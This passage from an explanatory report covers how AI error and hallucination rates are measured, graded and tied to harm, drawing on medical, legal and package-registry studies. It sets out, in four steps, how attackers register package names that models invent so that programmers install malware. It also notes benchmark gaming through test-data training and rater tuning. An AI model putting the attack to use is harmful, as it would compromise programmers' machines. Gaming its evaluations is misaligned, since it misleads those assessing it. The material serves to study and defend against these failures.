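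*Beyond Case Law* (2026) provides a real example of such a strict grader. It compared a model's grades for legal answers with those of two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers and the relevant documents. The model agreed with them 88.3% of the time, but it marked 37.9% of the answers as wrong, while they marked 28.0%. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. By these figures, its sensitivity to wrong answers was about 97% and its specificity 85%. If the same grader marked 20% of another batch as wrong, the corrected estimate of the share that were wrong would be about 6%.

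#### How uncertain the corrected rate is

People have to measure sensitivity and specificity by grading some of the same answers as the model, and those measurements have errors too. In the example where the observed rate is 5%, a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.97 would reduce the estimate from 2.6% to zero, and a specificity of 0.99 would raise it to 5.1%.

Lee and colleagues therefore provide an interval that includes the uncertainty in all three inputs. Suppose the model grades 1,000 answers, and people have tested it on 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The interval around 2.6% then runs from 0 to about 7%. If they test it on 1,000 right answers instead of 100, the interval narrows to between about 0.5% and 5%. The extra right answers help so much because nearly all of the assistant's answers are right, so specificity matters most.

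With the same effort, people could have graded 1,100 of the assistant's answers directly, which would have given an interval of about 1.8% to 3.7%. Lee and colleagues work out when corrected model grades are more precise than direct human grading with the same number of human labels. When 2.6% of answers are wrong, a grader that is equally good at judging right and wrong answers has to be correct almost 98% of the time to beat direct human grading, even if it grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven model graders they tested was good enough on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

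An organisation with a low target can usually measure the rate most reliably by having people grade a random sample. Model grades can still add some precision. In prediction-powered inference, people grade a random part of the sample and the model grades all of it. The evaluator then takes the human result and adds a fraction of the difference between the model's rate on the whole sample and its rate on the part people graded. Suppose people find 3% of the answers in their part wrong, while the model flags 5.6% of that part and 5% of the whole sample. With a fraction of 0.4, the estimate is 3% + 0.4 × (5% − 5.6%), or about 2.8%. The method chooses the fraction to minimise the uncertainty, so a poor grader has little influence.

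#### When the correction gives a wrong answer

The correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the audited answers as on the human-graded test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether they stay the same from one model's answers to another's. Fiedler used Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that flags right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0.

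| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were far worse at judging one model than the other. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, one biology comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak grader, a large difference in J made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one. The formula divides by J, so a small J also magnifies every mistake. The organisation therefore needs to retest its grader on the new assistant's answers if it switches assistants.

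Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by using human grades of the system under audit. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the human-graded answers contain a different share of errors than the rest, for example because reviewers picked difficult cases. Selecting the answers for human grading at random prevents this bias.

A grader that misses most errors is the most dangerous kind, because its reports look excellent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader that monitored agents handling multi-turn transactions and found that it caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one setting, it reported a defect rate of 0%. According to the study, nobody can put a limit on the true rate from such a result without independent human grades. If a grader flags none of 300 answers, the rule of three puts the error rate at no more than about 1%, but if the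 grader catches only one error in five, the true rate could be as high as 5%.

### How often model graders agree with people

OpenAI used a model with web access to grade GPT-5's factual errors in real ChatGPT use. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

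That is plausible, since a model can keep searching after a reviewer would tire, but 75% agreement is weak support for a published error rate of 4.5%. The two disagreed on a quarter of the claims, more than five times the rate being measured. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether 4.5% is too high or too low and, as with the citation checkers, it can be high even when the grader catches almost no errors. To correct the 4.5%, a reader would need the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately.

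Studies from 2026 mostly report higher agreement, though on different tasks. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared how people and several models judged whether sources supported the claims of AI search systems. The models agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims. Two people agreed with each other on 88% of 49 claims, so the best models agreed with a person about as often as another person did. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the annotator and flagged 12 claims that the annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the weakest agreement and tended to be lenient. Switching graders from GPT-5.2 to Grok 4.1 Fast could therefore lower an organisation's measured error rate without any change in the assistant.

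People's labels can be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) looked at summaries where two models agreed with each other but not with the original human labels. New human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of these cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. The adjudicators tended to call a summary hallucinated whenever they saw any inconsistency, which may have influenced the result. Still, correcting an estimate with careless labels only moves it towards the labellers' mistakes. Two people should label each answer in the grader test independently, then settle their disagreements by checking the source.

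Access to the source matters even more for the model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), three graders judged factual claims without a reference text. All three were highly confident but agreed poorly with the labels. The staff assistant's grader therefore needs the organisation's current policies, and it needs testing even if its stated confidence is high.

### The changes to GPT-6 Astra's published rate

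Readers can make few of these checks when they have only a percentage, as the launch of GPT-6 Astra showed. According to Forlini, an archived copy of OpenAI's announcement from 2:23 p.m. on 3 September 2026 gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and a copy from 5:20 p.m. gave it as 2%. By the following evening, the published figure was 4.2% again.

OpenAI pointed to ordinary variation between runs and said it had made fixes so that the figures were its "best estimate of available model performance". It didn't say which fix changed the hallucination rate or why the first figure returned. It was more specific about a cybersecurity score that had also changed, saying that the higher result came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

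The Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had not disclosed even the number of test items, which readers need to judge whether the difference between the two Astra figures could be luck. With 240 items, the figures would correspond to about ten errors and five, a difference that luck could easily produce. With 5,000, they would correspond to 210 and 100, and luck would not be a credible explanation. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell and rose again along with Astra's, which may point to a shared cause such as a change in settings or grading.

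According to a note on OpenAI's announcement, its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any reasoning setting. When results are noisy, the best of several overstates the model's real performance on average. Customers who use another setting may also get a different error rate.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel, told Forlini that companies should report what changed about an assessment whenever they revise a result. OpenAI did much of this later that month for a different test. According to the change log in its system card for Astra, OpenAI revised the model's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

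### What a reported figure must disclose

The Texas agreement requires a definition and a method. For a reader to judge whether a system has met a target, a report needs more detail:

- what counts as an error, including how graders treat partly wrong answers and different levels of severity;
- the denominator, and the number of abstentions;
- the number of items checked and the number of errors found, as well as the percentage;
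- where the items came from, how the evaluator selected them, and the dates they cover;
- the exact model version, effort setting, instructions, tools and documents;
- the number of runs, and whether the figure is their average or the best of them;
- who or what graded the answers, which sources the grader could consult, and its sensitivity and specificity on this system's answers;
- the observed rate, any corrected rate, and a 95% interval that allows for clustering and for uncertainty about the grader;
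- every revision, with the old value, the new value, the date and the reason.

Two reviewers with access to the current policies checked 1,200 of the staff assistant's answers from October, chosen at random with no more than one per conversation. They counted partly wrong answers as wrong, left out 90 abstentions and settled their disagreements together. They found 12 wrong answers, or 1.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 1.7%. The assistant ran with the same version and settings that staff use, and the organisation has not revised the figure. The earlier sample of 400 also gave a rate of 1%, but with 1,200 answers the whole interval is below the 2% ceiling.

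## Testing whether the figures track harm

The October audit put the staff assistant's error rate at 1.0%, with the whole interval below the 2% ceiling. The organisation set that ceiling because wrong answers can injure people or cost them time and money, but the reviewers counted only wrong answers. For N answers, the expected harm is roughly

$$\text{harm}=N\times\sum_{s}e_s\,(1-c_s)\,a_s\,d_s$$

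Here, s is a grade of severity, such as minor or severe, and e_s is the share of answers with an error of that grade. c_s is the share of those errors that someone catches in time, a_s is the share of the uncaught errors that someone acts on, and d_s is the average damage when they do.

An error rate is the sum of the e_s and leaves out the formula's other terms. A lower rate means less harm if the errors are about as severe as before, people are about as likely to catch them, and about as many people use the answers in the same way.

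### Two systems and 100,000 answers

Suppose two assistants each give 100,000 answers. A minor error might be a wrong room number, and a severe one a wrong drug dose.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 (1%) | 3,000 (3%) |
| Share of errors that are severe | one in 10 | one in 100 |
| Severe errors | 100 | 30 |
| Minor errors | 900 | 2,970 |

With a 2% ceiling, A passes and B fails, although B makes fewer than a third as many severe errors.

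B also makes over 2,000 more minor errors, so which system is safer depends on how much worse a severe error is than a minor one. If one severe error does as much damage as w minor ones, A's total is 900 + 100w and B's is 2,970 + 30w. The totals are equal when w is about 30, so A does less harm if w is lower and B does less if it is higher. The organisation has to choose w from what it knows about its own work, because no audit of error rates can supply it.

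The chance of catching an error can reverse the order again. Suppose A's 100 severe errors all concern medicines, and a pharmacist who checks those answers catches 80 of them. B's severe errors concern fire safety, and nobody checks them. Then 20 of A's severe errors get through, compared with all 30 of B's.

Use can change too. If a new version of A halves the error rate to 0.5%, staff may trust it more and ask three times as many questions. With the same mix of errors, it would then give 1,500 wrong answers, 150 of them severe, which is more than before. (The extra right answers have value as well, so this isn't an argument against improving the assistant.)

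A routine audit is too small to measure severe errors. In a random sample of 1,200 answers, reviewers would expect to find about one severe error from A and would have a 30% chance of finding none. They can find more by sampling high-stakes questions separately. If 5,000 of A's answers concern medicines and contain all 100 severe errors, reviewers who checked 1,200 of those would expect to find about 24. To get an overall error rate, they would weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all answers.

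### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what people take it to measure. A mathematics exam with wordy questions partly measures reading, so a low mark may not mean the student is weak at mathematics.

AI benchmarks often have this problem. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. They found weaknesses in the definitions, tasks and scoring that undermined the conclusions people drew from the results. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Among other things, the paper recommends defining the phenomenon first and justifying why the test measures it.

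Each line of the target sheet invites a conclusion that someone could test:

| Target | What readers will probably conclude | A test of that conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error at most 0.05 | Staff can tell which answers to doubt | Do staff who see the percentage reject more wrong answers, without rejecting more right ones? |
| At least 95% of citations verified | Staff can rely on a statement that has a citation | Are cited statements true more often than uncited ones? |
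| User-reported hallucinations under 1% | Answers are rarely wrong | Do reports rise and fall with the error rate in random audits? |

The third line, on hallucination, fails its test in the earlier example of a switch between two systems, where errors halved but reports rose. The second, on citations, can fail even when every citation supports its statement, because the cited policy may itself be wrong. Whether the first, on calibration, passes depends on how people read a confidence figure, which experiments have examined.

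A measure should also cover the kinds of error that cause the harm. All three measures count only errors in what the assistant wrote, so they miss warnings it left out. Medical studies have measured how much these omissions matter.

### Severity and omissions in medicine

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

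| | Errors | Share of sentences | Major errors | Share of errors that were major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, in 12,999 note sentences | 191 | 1.47% | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions, in 49,590 transcript sentences | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, meaning that it could have changed a patient's care. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors. A hallucination rate would therefore have left out 77% of the major errors.

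The hallucination rate would also have been a poor guide to improvement. Over one series of prompt changes, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. In another comparison, a new writing style reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. Someone who watched only the hallucination rate would have seen almost no benefit from the first change and might have rejected the second. Each count comes from only 25 notes, written by a model that is now old, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

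Their five-grade scale for harm includes the number of people affected as well as the injury. The same injury moves up one grade if it affects several patients instead of one. An organisation could borrow this for its own severity scale, because an assistant can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded medical advice, where omitting a needed action can be as dangerous as recommending a wrong one. They built 100 cases from written questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or below counted as a harm of commission, and failing to recommend one rated 7 or above counted as a harm of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

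Advice from 20 language models and four clinical search tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. Its hallucination rate would be zero because it never states a falsehood, but it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model.

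The omission figures are probably too high as a guide to practice. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Wu and colleagues say their figures indicate performance on these cases, not rates of real clinical events.

One study combined errors into a single score by giving mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. It chose these weights because nearby values ranked the models almost identically, so they are weak evidence of how much worse a severe error is for a patient. Under these weights, system A scores 3,300 and system B 3,690, which puts A slightly ahead because lower is better. An organisation that thinks a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as a wrong room number would get 10,900 for A and 5,970 for B, which puts B well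 ahead.

Ignoring omissions can also reverse a ranking. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from what they said (commission) and harm from what they left out (omission). GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus on commission (0.09 against 0.16) but worse on omission (1.13 against 0.79). Opus also assigned these scores, which may have favoured it. Still, every model's omission score was higher than any model's commission score.

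Severe-error rates need definitions and denominators as much as hallucination rates do. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. In Asgari and colleagues' study, major hallucinations made up 0.65% of note sentences. These results are not comparable with each other or with the 2.9% to 24.6% in Wu and colleagues' study.

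The staff assistant's reviewers can count omissions if each reference answer lists what an adequate reply must contain. Suppose someone asks whether unused leave carries over. "Yes, up to five days" may be true, but if the policy requires an application by 1 December and the answer omits this, the person could lose all five days.

### Court cases with fabricated citations

Courts keep unusually good records of what happens after an AI error, because judges explain their decisions in writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually fabricated citations. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

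The consequences vary widely:

- The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. She had used AI to write most or all of a brief, had not checked it, and was not forthcoming when the court asked.
- An Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator. An expert called it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).
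- A Florida case led to an award of more than $85,000 in attorney fees and a disciplinary referral, as UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports.
- In a Mississippi case in Charlotin's database, the court disqualified the lawyer, imposed a fine and required an audit of all past filings.

These sanction amounts are a poor measure of severity, because a sanction can depend on how candid the lawyer was as well as on the error, as the Fifth Circuit's order shows. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes sanctions as "reactive and unevenly applied".

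The Mississippi filing contained one invented case and three real cases that the lawyer had misrepresented, so an existence check would have caught one error in four. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. The cases were real, so they would have passed an existence check before and after his correction. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) also counts as legal errors arguments that subtly damage the client's position, which no citation check is designed to find.

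#### What the number of cases can show

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19%. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

That may well be right, but the counts alone can't establish it. A case enters the database only if someone files a fabricated citation, an opponent or judge notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. If twice as many people used AI to write filings and each filing were half as likely to contain a fabrication, the count would stay the same. Even if the models didn't change, the count would fall if lawyers checked more citations before filing, or if judges stopped mentioning fabricated ones in their decisions. The latest figures may also rise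 as Charlotin finds more decisions.

The mix of people in such databases is equally hard to interpret. Most of the cases worldwide involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, found that nearly all of a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers came from solo or small firms. Those lawyers may make more errors, or large firms may catch theirs before filing. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers. Lee warns that the figures don't establish how error rates compare between groups, and his collection includes suspected and disputed cases.

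Charlotin thinks the total is small, all things considered, while Lee still sees a significant problem. The counts cannot settle this because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. The databases do show that the harm is real, what forms it takes, and roughly the minimum number of times it has happened. Calculating a rate would require a random sample of filings, including those that nobody challenged. In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find.

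### Invented package names as a means of attack

When a model invents a software package, the usual result is a small nuisance: the programmer tries to install it and gets an error message. The same mistake becomes dangerous if someone has registered the name. Churilov describes how such an attack works:

1. The attacker asks models many programming questions and collects the names of packages that don't exist.
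2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names. This is free, and neither of the two registries he studied reviews first uploads.
3. A programmer asks a model a similar question and receives code that uses the invented name.
4. The programmer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

The model's hallucination rate is the same before and after step 2, but the expected harm is not.

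An attacker benefits most from package names that models invent repeatedly. Suppose one model invents a package in 500 of 10,000 replies, with a different name each time, and another invents one in only 100 of 10,000, but always with the same name. An attacker who registers one name can reach one user of the first model and 100 users of the second, although the first has five times the error rate.

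Real models do invent the same names repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), whose study Churilov replicated, took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models had invented. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in his data but 42% of the times a model used one. An attacker can't register all of them, since registries block some names and reserve others for their owners.

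Churilov estimates that a search on the scale of his would cost about $1,160, yet people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names about six months later. At least one of the 25 carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of them, and researchers sometimes register such names to protect them. At least 23 other packages that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Churilov accidentally left his list of shared names public for those six months and found no sign that this led to more registrations, though his study could have detected only a large effect. These findings do not show how many programmers, if any, installed a malicious package because a model suggested it.

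The number of different invented names and how often each recurs are therefore worth reporting beside the rate. Repetition also helps defenders, because a registry can block names that models repeatedly invent.

### How people respond to stated confidence

Calibration error can affect harm only through what people do with the confidence they see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated the accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

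Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to express low, medium or high certainty to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a model can have well-calibrated internal scores and still mislead its users if its prose sounds equally sure of everything. The experiment measured what people believed about the answers but not how they would act on them.

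In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. They still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

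Knowing when to doubt an answer doesn't always lead to a better decision. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict other people's incomes with the help of a model. Showing the model's confidence helped people trust it at the right times but did not make their final decisions more accurate, probably because people found the same cases hard as the model did and had no better answer to give. Knowing that an answer about employee leave is doubtful is more useful if the person can check the policy or call the personnel department.

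The lowest calibration error does not necessarily produce the best decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made an AI adviser appear more confident than it should have been, and people's final answers improved. People had been giving good advice too little weight, and the exaggeration partly corrected this. Exaggerating the staff assistant's confidence would be risky, though, because people who already overestimate a model, as in Steyvers and colleagues' study, would follow more of its mistakes.

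An accurate warning from a model doesn't help if the reader leaves it out, and this kind of underuse is a real problem in medicine. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The physicians did better with AI, but often left out the model's appropriate recommendations. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's advice.

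Outside experiments, some people say that the stakes affect their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. About 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, such as its importance. If staff check important answers more carefully, severe errors are more likely to be caught than minor ones. Self-reports are weak evidence that staff do this, so the organisation could also record how often people open the cited document.

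### The case for simple measures as early warnings

Severe errors are rare and their harm may take months to appear, so an organisation that waited for injuries or losses would learn of a fault too late. A simple error rate is available within days of an update. It can also reveal a fault that causes errors of every severity, such as a search tool that has started to retrieve old policies.

One of Asgari and colleagues' experiments supports this use. They had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and compared the results with those from an earlier prompt:

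| In 25 notes | Earlier prompt | With the extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 |

Any one of these counts would have been cause for alarm. The team rejected the change on the counts alone, without a clinical safety assessment, and was surely right to do so.

A low or falling rate is much weaker evidence about harm. In the same study, 25 notes contained only 4 hallucinations but 61 major omissions. It is therefore reasonable to investigate whenever a simple measure gets worse, but unsafe to conclude from a good figure that the system does little harm.

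We don't yet know how strongly the simple measures predict harm. None of the studies described here measured calibration error, citation verification or a hallucination rate in a working system and then followed what happened to the people who relied on it. Asgari and colleagues graded what an error could do if nobody corrected it, and Wu and colleagues scored written plans. The court records document harm but don't give a rate, and Churilov's data end when a package is registered.

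Reviews suggest that medical research rarely tests whether error figures track harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* reviewed 11 studies, of which two measured hallucination and none tested a model prospectively in clinical use.

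The invented organisation can begin to collect the missing evidence for its own assistant. It can ask the 12 people who received the wrong answers found in the October audit whether they acted on the answer, who noticed the mistake, and what it cost to put right. Suppose three of them acted on it and one lost €400 on a travel claim. With so few cases, the true share who act on a wrong answer could be anywhere from 9% to 53%. If the organisation asks the same questions after every audit and pools the replies, it will gradually learn whether its error rate and the cost of its errors rise and fall together.

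## Choosing thresholds, pairing measures and acting on a miss

The staff assistant met its 2% ceiling in October, but the organisation has never explained why the ceiling is 2%. It could base the ceiling on the error rate of the people the assistant replaces, the harm it is willing to tolerate, or the assistant's own past results. With plausible numbers, these methods give ceilings of 3%, 0.4% and 1% respectively.

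### Matching the people the assistant replaces

Suppose the personnel department used to answer staff questions by e-mail. Reviewers grade 1,200 of its old replies by the rule they use for the assistant and find 36 wrong, or 3%. If the assistant's error rate stays at or below a 3% ceiling, staff are no more likely to get a wrong answer than before.

An organisation without such records might borrow a published baseline, but published baselines vary widely. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of whether references in medical writing support the claims they are cited for. It found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source, with no improvement since the 1980s. A target of 95% for citation support is therefore stricter than the standard met in published medical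 writing, even if only serious errors count. But the total error rate in any single study could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%, so an organisation could justify almost any threshold by choosing which study to cite.

People may also expect more of a machine. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal poll at a Danish hospital, where 44 radiology staff accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people reporting on knee osteoarthritis and 6.8% from AI. (The analysis left out one person who would have accepted 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the AI average to about 8.4%.)

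Two participants in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, gave a good reason for a stricter standard when they pointed out that one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI system's errors can be systematic. Volume is another reason. If the personnel department answered 5,000 e-mails a month and the assistant answers 50,000 questions, the same 3% error rate means 1,500 wrong answers instead of 150.

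### Working back from tolerable harm

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers' inconsistent baselines with established risk standards, which typically use explicit methods to determine how much risk is tolerable. For the assistant, the calculation is short:

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{H}{N\,s\,(1-c)}$$

The ceiling on the error rate is H / (N × s × (1 − c)), where H is the largest tolerable number of uncaught severe errors a month, N is the number of answers a month, s is the share of errors that are severe, and c is the share of severe errors that someone catches in time. Suppose the organisation tolerates five uncaught severe errors a month in 50,000 answers, 5% of errors are severe, and people catch half of those. The ceiling is then 5 / (50,000 × 0.05 × 0.5), or 0.4%. That allows 200 wrong answers a month, including ten severe ones, five of which would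 go uncaught.

October's error rate of 1.0% implies 12 or 13 uncaught severe errors a month. The audit met the old ceiling but clearly misses the new one of 0.4%, because the whole interval, from 0.6% to 1.7%, is above it.

The ceiling depends heavily on how many severe errors people catch:

| Severe errors caught | Ceiling on wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 2% |

The old 2% ceiling would therefore be defensible if checks caught nine severe errors in ten.

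The method needs estimates that few organisations have. If the 5% came from finding 10 severe errors among 200 confirmed ones, the true share could be from 2.7% to 9.0%, which would put the ceiling between about 0.7% and 0.2%. Five a month is also an average, so an assistant exactly at the ceiling would exceed five in more than a third of months. Keeping to five or fewer in 19 months out of 20 would require a ceiling of about 0.2%.

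*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the same difficulty for much larger dangers. It describes limits on risk as more principled than limits on capability, but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends using the risk limit to help set a capability limit, and basing decisions mainly on the capability limit. The organisation can likewise set the limit of five errors first, derive the 0.4% from it, and audit against the 0.4%. Someone with the authority to accept the harm has to choose the limit of five, because no formula can supply it.

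The calibration target can come from a similar calculation. Suppose the organisation uses stated confidence to decide which answers to review, and each mistake costs L euros. Acting on miscalibrated confidence then loses on average at most ECE × L per answer, compared with knowing each confidence group's true accuracy. If mistakes cost €20 and the organisation tolerates a loss of €1 per answer, it can accept an ECE of 0.05. If mistakes cost €500, the same ECE allows a loss of up to €25 per answer, and it would be safer to review every answer at €5 each.

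### Starting from past results

Basing the threshold on October's 1.0% is the easiest method because the organisation already has the number. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on running online services, advises against it because a team may commit to a level that takes heroic effort to maintain. However, Google's *Implementing SLOs* accepts current performance as a starting point when nothing better is available and there is a process for revising the target. In its worked example, a service that handled 97.123% of requests successfully gets an initial target of 97%.

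The assistant's past results show what is achievable, but not what is acceptable. Tightening the target to match each new result also creates a bad incentive, called a ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how Soviet factory managers avoided exceeding their targets by much, because planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output. A supplier paid to meet such a target would have the same reason to hold back an improvement.

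The harm calculation is the best basis for the ceiling on wrong answers. The other two methods help check whether the assistant is worse than what it replaced and whether the ceiling is achievable. Google also recommends starting with a loose target and tightening it. That is sensible when a miss means a slow web page, but if the assistant can't yet meet a ceiling that limits injuries or losses, the organisation should restrict its use or add review rather than raise the ceiling.

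### What happens when a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed" on them for purposes of control. The familiar form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

This can happen without any dishonesty. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish several ways that pursuing a metric too hard goes wrong, including simple selection. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of the assistant on 400 answers each, and all ten have a true error rate of 1%. The best will typically show about one error, a rate of 0.25%, and the developer will naturally release that version, even though its true rate is still 1%.

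Incentives can also break the link between a measure and its purpose. In an example from *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts awarding marks for questions. Students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning.

#### English hospital targets

Some of the best evidence comes from England's National Health Service. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave each NHS organisation a published rating of zero to three stars, based largely on targets such as waiting times. Managers of failing organisations risked losing their jobs.

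Reported results improved dramatically. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. But Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming:

- A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour clock had not started.
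- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

The official figure for patients seen within four hours reached 96% in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported waiting less than four hours. Ambulance trusts also defined life-threatening calls differently, with the share of emergency calls in that category ranging from under 10% to over 50%, and the eight-minute target applied only to those calls. Nobody systematically audited the data, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

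#### AI metrics

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks. A benchmark score is informative only while it correlates with the ability it is supposed to measure. The correlation weakens when developers train on data that includes the test questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' preferences, and the score then increasingly reflects how much they have optimised for it.

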